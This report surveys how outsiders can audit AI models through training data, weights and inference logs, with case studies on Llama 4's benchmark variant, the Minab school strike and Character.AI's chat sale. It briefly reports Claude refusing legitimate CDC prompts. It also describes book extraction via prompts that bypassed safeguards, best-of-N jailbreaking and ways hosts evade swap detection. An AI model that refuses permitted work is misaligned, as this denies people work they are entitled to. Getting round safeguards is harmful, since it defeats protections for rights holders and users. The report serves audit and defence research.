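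False positives are a worse problem for anyone who wants to use the result as evidence. Suppose a test wrongly flags 5% of texts that the model never saw. A newspaper that runs 1,000 articles through it will get about 50 hits even if the developer used none of them. To measure that rate, the tester needs to run the test on a version of the model trained without those articles, which only the developer could produce. Comparing them with newer articles doesn't solve this, since the model may predict the older ones better because they discuss events covered elsewhere in its training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues put their conclusion in the title of a 2024 paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained on Your Data*.

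Researchers have responded by testing whole datasets, adding up many weak signals instead of relying on one. This should help a publisher with a large archive more than a novelist with one book. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but if the comparison articles differ systematically from the archive, it will only make a wrong answer look more certain.

A publisher who plans ahead can get better evidence that a model was trained on its text. It could generate 1,000 random strings, hide one on its website and keep the rest private. If a model later assigns the published string a higher probability than any of the other 999, the chance of that happening without training on the string is 1 in 1,000. The publisher would need access to the model's word probabilities. A negative result would mean little, because the developer's filters might have removed the string. The method also doesn't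 work for text that developers have already collected.

### Recovering memorised text

Extraction, in which the tester gets the model to reproduce a text, produces much stronger evidence than measuring how well the model predicts it. In the standard method, the tester takes 100 tokens of a known text, gives the model the first 50 and counts a success if it produces the next 50 exactly.

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues recovered entire books almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights are public. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to do the same with four commercial models, which have safeguards against this. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking until it refused or stopped, or until the budget ran out. They counted only long passages that closely matched the original.

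Researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 required prompts designed to get around their safeguards. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorised.

Ahmed and colleagues tested something close to the best case, mostly choosing books that Llama was already known to have memorised, and in most of their experiments they still recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, reproduced nearly all of two copyrighted books and two older ones. A model would not produce most of a novel by coincidence, so an auditor who gets a result like that from a model without web access can be confident that the text was in the training data. The auditor still won't know whether the developer got the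 text from a purchased copy, a pirated one or a website that had posted the book, and the difference may matter a great deal in court.

Failure to extract a text is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on it. Models memorise only part of their training data, and a safeguard can hide what they have memorised. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, so we can't tell from that result whether it could have produced the second. The developer also controls whether anyone can repeat the test. Ahmed and colleagues ran their experiments in August and September 2025, and by the end of November Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface. An author who then wanted to test her own book would have needed another way to reach the model, if there was one.

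### When the corpus is open

If the developer publishes the corpus, the auditor can inspect it directly. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, which its creators used to train a small model, OLMo-1B, that they also released. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that traces a model's answers back to training text in corpora of this scale.

OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training corpus, retrieves the documents that contain them and ranks those documents by how closely they match. It depends on an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, each step of a search rules out half of the remaining positions, so finding a phrase among three trillion positions takes about 42 steps.

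Exact matching is fast, but it misses text that has been slightly changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on computer code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it trailed by 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points on a score that is higher when the true source ranks near the top of the list. A match also shows only that the text was available to the model, which might have given the same answer because of many other documents.

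Even so, an open corpus lets auditors show that a text was absent, which no outside test can do. If an exact search of the complete corpus finds none of a novel's sentences, the developer did not train on that text, though the corpus could still contain a paraphrase or translation. Auditors could also check whether the training data included the questions used to test a model. None of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their test data, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

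Openness did not obviously reduce performance at small scale. OLMo-1B did better on average than TinyLlama, the most comparable model, and won on four of eight tasks. But a 1-billion-parameter model from 2024 is weak evidence of what a leading developer would lose by being open today. A fully open corpus would have to exclude most of the archives the developer had licensed, which it could not lawfully publish, and its users' chats, which it should not publish. Competitors would get the results of the developer's filtering for free, and copyright owners could search the files for their own work before deciding whether to sue.

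A developer might instead keep the corpus private and let auditors search an index of it. This would avoid most of these drawbacks and let auditors answer many of the same questions, but they still couldn't confirm that the index covered all the training data. Publication has the same problem, because a developer could release one dataset and train on another. Researchers have proposed cryptographic proofs of training data to address this.

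## Model weights: who stores them and whether the tested model is the one in use

An auditor who has a model's weights can run the model and see what it does, which most other records don't allow. But the company that holds the weights may not share them, and the public may be using a different version from the one the auditor tests.

### Where the weights are

Weights are usually in one of four places, and each gives different people control over the model.

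| Where the weights are | Who can copy or change them | Who can withdraw the model | What an outside auditor can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers that the developer runs | The developer | The developer | Queries, unless the developer allows more |
| A cloud company's platform | Whoever operates the model there, which may be the cloud company or the developer | The operator | Queries through a customer account, unless the operator allows more |
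| A customer's own hardware or closed network | The customer, subject to its contract | The customer | Whatever the customer allows |
| Public download | Anyone | Nobody, once others have copies | Any test, given enough computing power |

Cloud platforms are the most confusing case because the company operating the model varies. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the models and has a separate account for each model developer in every region, so there may be many copies of Claude that Anthropic can't inspect. Microsoft Foundry looks similar to customers, but when they run Claude there on Microsoft's Azure cloud, Anthropic operates the model, according to its article *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. To find out which weights produced an answer, an auditor would start with AWS for Bedrock and with Anthropic for Foundry on Azure.

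Some customers run models on networks that the developer can't reach. In April 2026 Anthropic told a US appeals court that it can't see, control or shut down Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it, according to Axios' report *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had reason to stress this because it was fighting the government's attempt to label it a supply chain risk, as Newsday (2026) reported. If Anthropic is right, it couldn't help an auditor examine that copy. The Pentagon can test a model before deploying it, but outsiders would need its permission. Anthropic also makes custom models for national security customers, and tests of the public Claude may not apply to those.

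### Old checkpoints, fine-tuned copies and retired models

Auditors often need a model version that is no longer in use. If the burst-pipe dispute takes a year to reach an auditor, the model that answered the customer may have been retired months earlier.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called this promise a step beyond anything other AI labs had done.

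Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of models that are publicly released or in significant internal use doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints. An auditor who wants to know when a model developed an unwanted behavior needs a series of checkpoints from the training run. An auditor who wants to confirm that the company released the model it tested needs the tested checkpoint, which may not fall into either category. Anthropic could delete all of these checkpoints without breaking its promise.

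Keeping weights also doesn't give anyone access to them. Anthropic describes its promise to keep weights as low-cost, but the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying claude.ai users and, by request, to users of its API (the interface other software uses to query a model). In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company declined to promise the same for every model.

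OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised versions, and as little as two weeks for previews. GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. After a model is shut down, the standard API no longer accepts requests for it. OpenAI's retirement policy does not commit it to keeping a retired model's weights, but some customers may be able to pay for continued access, which implies that OpenAI keeps at least some of them.

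Campaigners who want GPT-4o back have asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights or, failing that, to promise not to delete them. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that OpenAI had not replied by October 2026. OpenAI may well be keeping the weights anyway, but an auditor can't rely on that.

Hosts set their own dates for withdrawing a model, so an auditor who misses one host's deadline may still be able to test the model through another. Microsoft set 31 March 2026 as the end of standard Azure deployments of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's own API will offer the same version until 14 January 2027.

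Fine-tuned copies have more than one custodian. When a customer fine-tunes a model on Bedrock, AWS creates a private copy for that customer, who can choose to manage the encryption key. An audit of the original model doesn't cover this copy. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with the model they came from, so a customer can lose access to the version an auditor later wants to examine.

### The Llama 4 that people voted for

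Even when the tested weights still exist, the public may be using a different system. The system that answers users' questions includes the weights, their numerical precision, the system prompt, the filters on questions and answers, and the rules that decide which model gets which question. The operator can change any of these after a test without changing the model's name.

A host may be tempted to save money by quantizing a model, which means storing each number in, say, 4 bits instead of 16 so that the model needs less memory. A host can also route requests to a different model. In September 2025, according to QbitAI, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that OpenAI was sending their emotional or sensitive conversations to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this was a safety measure. From 1 December 2026, Google was due to answer requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini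 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to a Japanese list of retirement dates, oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）* (2026). Google announced this change, but a researcher who repeated an old test under the old name would still be testing a different model.

The best-known case of a company testing one version of a model and releasing another is Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, promoted the Llama 4 Maverick model with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The score put Maverick in second place, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta released for download. LMArena later ranked the released model 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

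The experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. It fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had disclosed the difference, but only in three words that a reader could easily miss. The fall of 30 places makes the gap in quality look larger than it was, since models' scores often differed only slightly.

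Some of the blame may lie with Meta's wider testing habits. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private models from Meta on LMArena's overall leaderboard and another 16 on its image leaderboard. Companies enter these models under code names before release. A company that enters many versions and publicises the best score benefits partly from luck. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported.

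### How to test whether a service is running the right model

An auditor who has the original weights can test whether a service is using them. Models answer with some randomness, so asking each one a question and checking for identical answers won't work. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a method that compares many answers instead:

1. Choose the prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 scraps of Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue.
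2. Collect an average of ten answers per prompt from the original weights and ten from the service, with the same settings.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same character.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets of answers:

   distance = average match within the original's answers + average match within the service's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

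5. Decide how often to tolerate a false alarm, say 5% of the time. Then draw two sets of answers from the original weights and calculate the distance between them, and repeat this 1,000 times. These distances are due to chance alone, so the threshold is the one that only 5% of them exceed.
6. Flag the service if its distance is above the threshold.

Suppose two answers from the original match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If an answer from the original and an answer from the service also match at 12 positions on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12), or zero. If they match at only nine, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or six. Whether six is large enough to flag depends on step 5.

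A test's power is the probability that it catches a real change. Gao and colleagues altered models in several ways, such as quantizing them or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text), and found a median power of 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only difference was between 32-bit and 16-bit weights, but that change is one of the least likely to matter to users.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. To be fair to the hosts, they flagged a service only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit weights. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so they would expect less than one false alarm if all 31 services used the original weights, but they flagged 11. Perplexity's services failed every test, and on the Wikipedia prompts its version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as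 much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Together AI's services passed every test. Liang co-founded Together AI, but the researchers did not share their results with it or any other host before publication. Each audit cost less than $1.

A failed test doesn't show whether the host quantized the model, fine-tuned it, or set up the software badly. The altered version may not be worse, since the distance between two services was only moderately correlated with the difference in their scores on a coding test. Gao and colleagues found only two companies that disclosed changes affecting the model's answers, so customers had little chance of finding out for themselves.

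### When the developer checks the hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, publishes the weights of Kimi K2, and many other companies host the model and sell access to it. Moonshot tests these hosted versions itself. It worries that bad hosting will hurt users and Kimi's benchmark results, as it explains in *K2 Vendor Verifier*.

Moonshot's test focuses on tool calls, the instructions a model sends to other software when it acts as an agent. The tester sends a fixed set of prompts to a host, then compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation of the test, uses 2,000 of these prompts and reports two main scores. One measures how closely the hosted model matches Moonshot's in when it calls a tool, and the other measures how many of its calls are correctly formatted.

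On 15 November 2025, Moonshot's standard service for Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls, and its Turbo service made 1,984. Fireworks, another host, made 1,703, or 13% fewer than Moonshot's standard service. Every call from all three had the correct format. A test that checked only format would have missed the difference, which could matter to someone whose agent fails to look something up.

These results don't show that Fireworks used different weights, because a host can have the right weights and still make mistakes in the surrounding software. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, had to debug its tool calls to approach the results of Moonshot's own service.

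Moonshot also competes with the hosts it tests, so it benefits if they look worse. Publishing the test helps, because a host that disputes its score can run the test itself. But publishing it also lets a dishonest host recognise the prompts and give them special treatment.

### Partial swaps and honest differences

A host that wants to cheat doesn't have to replace the model for everyone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several ways to avoid detection, including swapping the model at random for some requests and behaving properly on benchmark questions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for how many queries it takes to catch a partial swap:

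queries = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that a substituted answer is recognisable, and δ is the auditor's accepted risk of missing the swap. If a host swaps 10% of requests, a fifth of the swapped answers are recognisable, and the auditor accepts a 5% risk, the formula gives about 150 queries. If the host swaps only 1%, the number rises to about 1,500. For quantization, q depends on both the prompt and the model, so the auditor may not know it in advance.

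An honest host can also fail a test for swapped models. Hosts choose their own temperature (the setting for how random the answers are), add penalties for repetition and insert system prompts, often without telling anyone. A test that treats every such choice as cheating will raise too many false alarms, but one that allows for all of them may miss real swaps.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish a host's settings from a partial model swap. Settings tend to shift all of the host's answers, while a partial swap adds a few odd ones. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how improbable each answer is under that model, then finds the single temperature that best accounts for the whole batch and counts the answers that remain very improbable. The auditor sets the threshold by running the same procedure on genuine answers produced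 under a range of legitimate settings.

Across 26 services that ran the model they claimed to, from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, this method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests, it caught a 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. Adapted versions of two older tests, one from Gao and colleagues and one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), caught no swaps in the main comparisons where the researchers tried them. The second test ranks each answer from the service against about 100 from the original model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

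The new method failed badly in one case, when the substitute was the previous Qwen model of the same size, taken from the developer's own platform and used with ordinary settings. It never caught a 10% swap and caught a 25% swap only 7% of the time. Such a substitution is a plausible way to cheat, since an older model of the same family might satisfy most customers.

### Testing without the original weights

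Auditors can track a service over time without access to its weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 services from ten companies every hour for more than four months, by requesting one token at a time along with its probability. It found 37 suspected changes at 29 services. When the researchers asked about them, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. The method shows when a service may have changed, but it would miss a host that used the wrong model from the start and never changed it.

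To check a reseller of closed models such as Claude and GPT, an auditor can use the developer's own service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers and tested 24 services from three of them, looking for answers characteristic of a different model from the one on sale. It treats a match as evidence of substitution, not proof. Models from the same family can behave alike, and a host can disguise the remaining differences with prompts or by editing the answers, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out.

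If the auditor suspects the developer itself, there is no independent reference. The developer could test one version of a closed model, sell another and use the second as the standard for everyone else. An outsider would need the tested checkpoint, or a hash of it made before release, and a way to confirm that the service is running those weights. Secure hardware can sign a statement about what it ran, but only if the company agrees to use it.

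These statistical tests compare many answers a service gives at the time of the test, so they cannot identify the model behind a single past answer.

### What open weights change

When a developer publishes a model's weights, auditors have white-box access without needing the developer's permission, and they can repeat another team's experiment on the same file. They can also keep a copy, so their research can continue if the developer retires the model. LMArena could correct the record on Llama 4 because it could get the released version. The identity tests that work best also use open weights, since the auditor needs a trustworthy original to compare with the service.

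Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous, and anyone can alter them. Gao and colleagues' test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, but only someone who suspects a change will run the test. The largest models also need more hardware than most people have. Gao and colleagues note that most users of Llama 3.1 405B have to rely on a host, which again raises the question of what the host is running.

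Even the original model can be hard to define. A 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model is an altered version, but Kimi K2 Thinking uses 4-bit weights by design, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking*, so a host running it at 4 bits may be serving the original unaltered. The developer's own service may also behave differently from the weights alone. TokenRhythm found that the developer of one of the tested models applies a penalty on its own service to reduce repetition, which an auditor has to allow for.

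Open weights also reveal little about how the developer made the model. QbitAI reports that one campaigner for the release of GPT-4o compared the weights to a finished dish and promised not to ask for the recipe. An auditor investigating copyright or poisoned training data would need to know how the model was made. Published weights don't show how a company uses them either. If the insurer had built its chatbot on an open model, an auditor could download an identical copy but would still need the insurer's records to explain the burst-pipe answer.

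## Inference logs: who records what a model said, and for how long

A customer might say her insurer's chatbot told her that her policy covered a burst pipe. If the insurer denies it, asking the chatbot again won't settle the dispute, because it may answer differently. Someone must have logged the original exchange and kept the log until the dispute arose.

### What a log can contain

A thorough inference log would record:

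- the full input, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation and any retrieved documents
- the output, both as the model produced it and as the user saw it
- the time, the account and the network address behind the request
- the model version, its settings and the servers that ran it
- the model's hidden reasoning
- calls to other software, and what came back
- the decisions of safety filters, and any risk scores

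Few logs contain all of this, because companies keep them for narrower purposes. OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" to enforce its usage policies. These may include prompts, responses and the results from classifiers, which are programs that check for misuse. An insurer's own log might have the text of the chat but not the classifier results, so an investigator may need both logs to reconstruct one answer.

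Many models write out hidden reasoning before they answer. Developers often show customers only a summary of it, so the full version may exist only in the log of whoever runs the model, if it exists at all. In the burst-pipe case, it could show whether the model had considered the policy's exclusions. If it had, the investigator would next examine the model and its instructions. If the exclusions never came up, the fault may lie in the search of the policy documents. Written reasoning isn't always an accurate account of what produced an answer, so it is more useful for finding leads than for proving a cause.

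Logs need to record the model version because models differ, but the name alone can mislead. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes faults that made some of Claude's answers worse for several weeks. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A customer's log would have shown the same model name for good and bad answers, so an investigator would have needed to know which servers handled each request to separate them.

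Filters can change an answer without changing the model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, especially for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. If one refuses a question that the other answers, the safeguards may be the only reason. Without a record of what the safeguards did, an investigator could wrongly attribute the difference to training.

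In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Government lawyers later repeatedly cited the refusals in court to defend the decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge for the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC had thought the limits malicious or even negligent. A log with the model version and the reason for each refusal would let an outsider check what happened without relying on either side.

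### Who keeps the logs

Who holds a log depends mostly on how the customer accesses the model. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets out the rules for its consumer plans, and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* does the same for its business products. The table also covers OpenAI's API terms and Anthropic's new rules for its strongest models, which it calls Mythos-class.

| Setting | Who holds the log | How long | Exceptions |
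|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat (Claude Free, Pro and Max) | Anthropic; the user can see the chat history | Until the user deletes the chat, plus up to 30 days | Up to five years if the user allows training, under Anthropic's October 2025 terms |
| Direct API (Anthropic and OpenAI) | The developer; the customer, if it saves a copy | Usually up to 30 days | Longer to deal with misuse or obey the law, or if the customer uses a feature that stores data |
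| Zero data retention | The customer, if it saves a copy | The supplier keeps no prompts or outputs after processing | Anthropic: 30 days for Mythos-class models since June 2026. OpenAI: suspected child abuse images, some features and some customers |
| Claude hosted by a cloud company | AWS for Bedrock; Google for its Agent Platform; unclear for Microsoft Foundry | 30 days for Mythos-class models | Other models follow the cloud company's terms and the customer's settings; AWS keeps nothing from Claude Opus 4.8 |
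| The customer's or a government's own network | The customer or government, and perhaps its contractors | Whatever they decide | The developer may see nothing, even if it suspects misuse |

The usual retention period is 30 days, but some business products keep data much longer. Claude Enterprise, which companies buy for their staff, keeps data indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's Responses API, one way to build applications on its models, stores responses for at least 30 days by default. Its features for storing conversations and files keep data until the customer deletes it. An investigator told that "the API keeps logs for 30 days" should therefore ask which features the deployer used.

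A customer can also shorten a long retention period. When a Claude Enterprise administrator saves a shorter one, everything older than that period becomes due for permanent deletion. Deletion can take several days if there is a lot of data, but Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the delay if they change their minds. A company that expected an investigation could therefore delete years of evidence from a settings page, unless it was already under a preservation order like the one a US court gave OpenAI over ChatGPT's logs.

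OpenAI must approve each customer for zero data retention. It leaves an approved customer's prompts and responses out of its abuse logs, but it still holds any conversations or files the customer stores with it. It also keeps for human review any image that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. When the model calls an outside service, that service can keep what it receives under its own policy, so an investigator who gets nothing from OpenAI might still find part of the exchange there.

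OpenAI can also deny a customer zero retention for particular models if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. It must first notify the customer in writing, which is fair to honest customers but gives dishonest ones time to stop.

An investigator can ask the wrong company for logs when a model is hosted in the cloud. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, retained data stays with AWS. If the customer uses Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the retained data, as it does for its own API. The insurer could truthfully say that it uses "Claude on AWS" in either case. For Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic explains that customers set retention for each Azure subscription, but not which company stores the data. Anthropic operates Claude on Foundry when it runs on Azure, so an investigator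 should probably ask both Anthropic and Microsoft.

### Different rules for the strongest models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended zero data retention for its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5. Every platform that offers these models has to retain prompts and outputs for 30 days. Customers that had zero retention must turn retention on to use these models, but they can keep zero retention for other models.

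Anthropic's reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. A filter that judges each prompt separately might block most of them without revealing that they are part of one attack. Espionage and extortion campaigns can be even more spread out.

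By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The conversations are deleted after 30 days unless a system has flagged them or the law requires Anthropic to keep them.

OpenAI chose a different approach, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing, which works like this:

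1. The customer stores its prompts and responses on infrastructure that it controls.
2. An automated system looks for signs of misuse across related exchanges.
3. If it finds any, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity.
4. The customer can choose to show OpenAI the content, for example to appeal against a penalty.

This could help investigators, because it requires the customer to store conversations that might not exist anywhere under ordinary zero retention. But a customer under investigation would also control the evidence. OpenAI could confirm that a severe alert of a certain type had occurred, but it couldn't show anyone the conversation.

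OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the content but couldn't read it, because only the customer would have the encryption keys. Another arrangement, Private Retention, stores encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure and rules out human review "unless required by applicable law". That exception suggests that OpenAI could open these logs if a court ordered it to.

Both companies designed these systems to catch customers who misuse a model. The systems do little for someone with a complaint about an ordinary answer. The burst-pipe exchange, for example, would probably not set off any alert.

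### The case for deleting logs and the case for keeping them

OpenAI's customers put health data, financial records, confidential business plans and unpublished research into its models. Some have promised their own clients that nobody else will keep copies. Not keeping logs prevents anyone from stealing, selling or subpoenaing them. Long retention exposes every user to these risks, though only a tiny share of conversations will ever matter to an investigation.

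The argument for keeping logs longer is that people often discover harm late. A patient may not learn for months that a chatbot gave her bad advice, and a pattern of discrimination may emerge only after many people compare their experiences. Thirty days may be enough to spot an attack in progress, but it is short for an insurance dispute, let alone a lawsuit. Logs can also clear a company of a false accusation.

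In many disputes, the person whose privacy is at stake is the one who wants the investigation. The customer with the burst pipe would presumably be happy to let an auditor read her chat. Cases are harder when the auditor also needs other people's conversations, for example to find out whether the chatbot gave everyone the same wrong answer.

A company may keep logs that its own engineers can't freely read. When faults reduced the quality of Claude's responses in 2025, Anthropic's privacy and security controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. These controls protected users but kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. Anthropic's tests had missed the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company promised better tools for investigating user reports without weakening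 users' privacy. An outside auditor under the same restrictions would probably have found the faults even harder to investigate.

As a compromise, a company could delete the text of a log after 30 days but keep the time, model version, server and filter decisions for several years. This wouldn't prove what the chatbot told the customer, but if she had saved a screenshot, the remaining record could show whether an exchange took place at that time and which model handled it. Even this poses a privacy risk, since when someone used a therapy chatbot can reveal a good deal about them.

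### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of US operations in Iran, a missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. US Central Command, which hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, was using Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to help produce "points of interest" and speed up decisions, according to *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026).

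In June, Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the school. He replied, "I don't know what role Claude or any other AI had", and added that Anthropic had no access to that information.

There is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't have the logs. In the supply chain case, Anthropic said that it could not view the military's prompts and that its role in deployment ended with supplying the model. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't access those either. Anthropic had an interest in saying all this, but the government, its opponent in court, ended up not disputing it.

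Amodei also said he thought a human had made the final decision, as Anthropic's principles require. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with not knowing how the military used the model. Anthropic contractually bans the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but it can't enforce the ban technically, and without logs it can't check whether the military is complying.

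The Pentagon is the most likely holder of the records, since it was using the system. Palantir and AWS may also hold them. Claude reached classified military work through partnerships with both, according to Outlook Business' *US Military Was Using Anthropic Models as It Bombed Iran*. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reports that the government and the cloud provider, AWS, would both have to approve any update to the military's Claude. This doesn't prove that either company kept logs or could read them.

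An investigator would want any exchange with Claude that concerned the school or its surroundings, along with the images and intelligence that Maven had at the time. Maven's records might show how the site became a target and whether a person or a program proposed it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned in Manson and Chang's article that human approval could become a "rubber stamp" as targeting gets faster. Records of who approved the target and when would help to test that, especially if they showed how long the reviewer spent on the decision.

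None of these records is public. It has not been established whether Claude processed anything about the school, whether any AI tool suggested the target, or whether the relevant logs still exist. Nothing public shows how long the military keeps its logs. If it deleted them after 30 days, as is common for commercial products, they would have been gone by the end of March, more than two months before Amodei's interview.

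The Pentagon may have answered some of this in its own investigation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg report that an unreleased internal review blamed the strike on flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. "Overreliance on AI" doesn't identify the tool involved or show whether it made a mistake or worked as intended on old information.

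Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting on this, adds that the report had been almost finished for months. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon still had not released its findings by 26 November.

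A developer may also be penalised for asking what its model did in a military operation. One of the Pentagon's stated reasons for labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk was that the company's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. The Pentagon was referring to a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a military software vendor, and the court record doesn't show what the executive was worried about. The judge ruled in August that the label was unlawful, but other developers may still have been deterred from asking such questions.

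### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Custody of a log can also change when the company holding it runs out of money. Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, often for weeks or months, and stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell its assets (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), including the chats.

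The chats came from more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors, according to a press release by California's attorney general summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Each chat is linked to the user's profile. The data also includes IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. Some people had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors.

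Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. They argued that Character.AI had promised users never to sell their data, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. Constantin added that the only disclosed bidder had existed for one day when the company picked it.

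By early November, 39 states and the District of Columbia had tried to attach nine conditions to how user data was handled. The 48-page contract form for bidders contained none of them, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. Smirks and Pangs then signed a $10 million deal that depended on moving the chats without asking users for further consent. The deal's promises about users' privacy end when the sale closes, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

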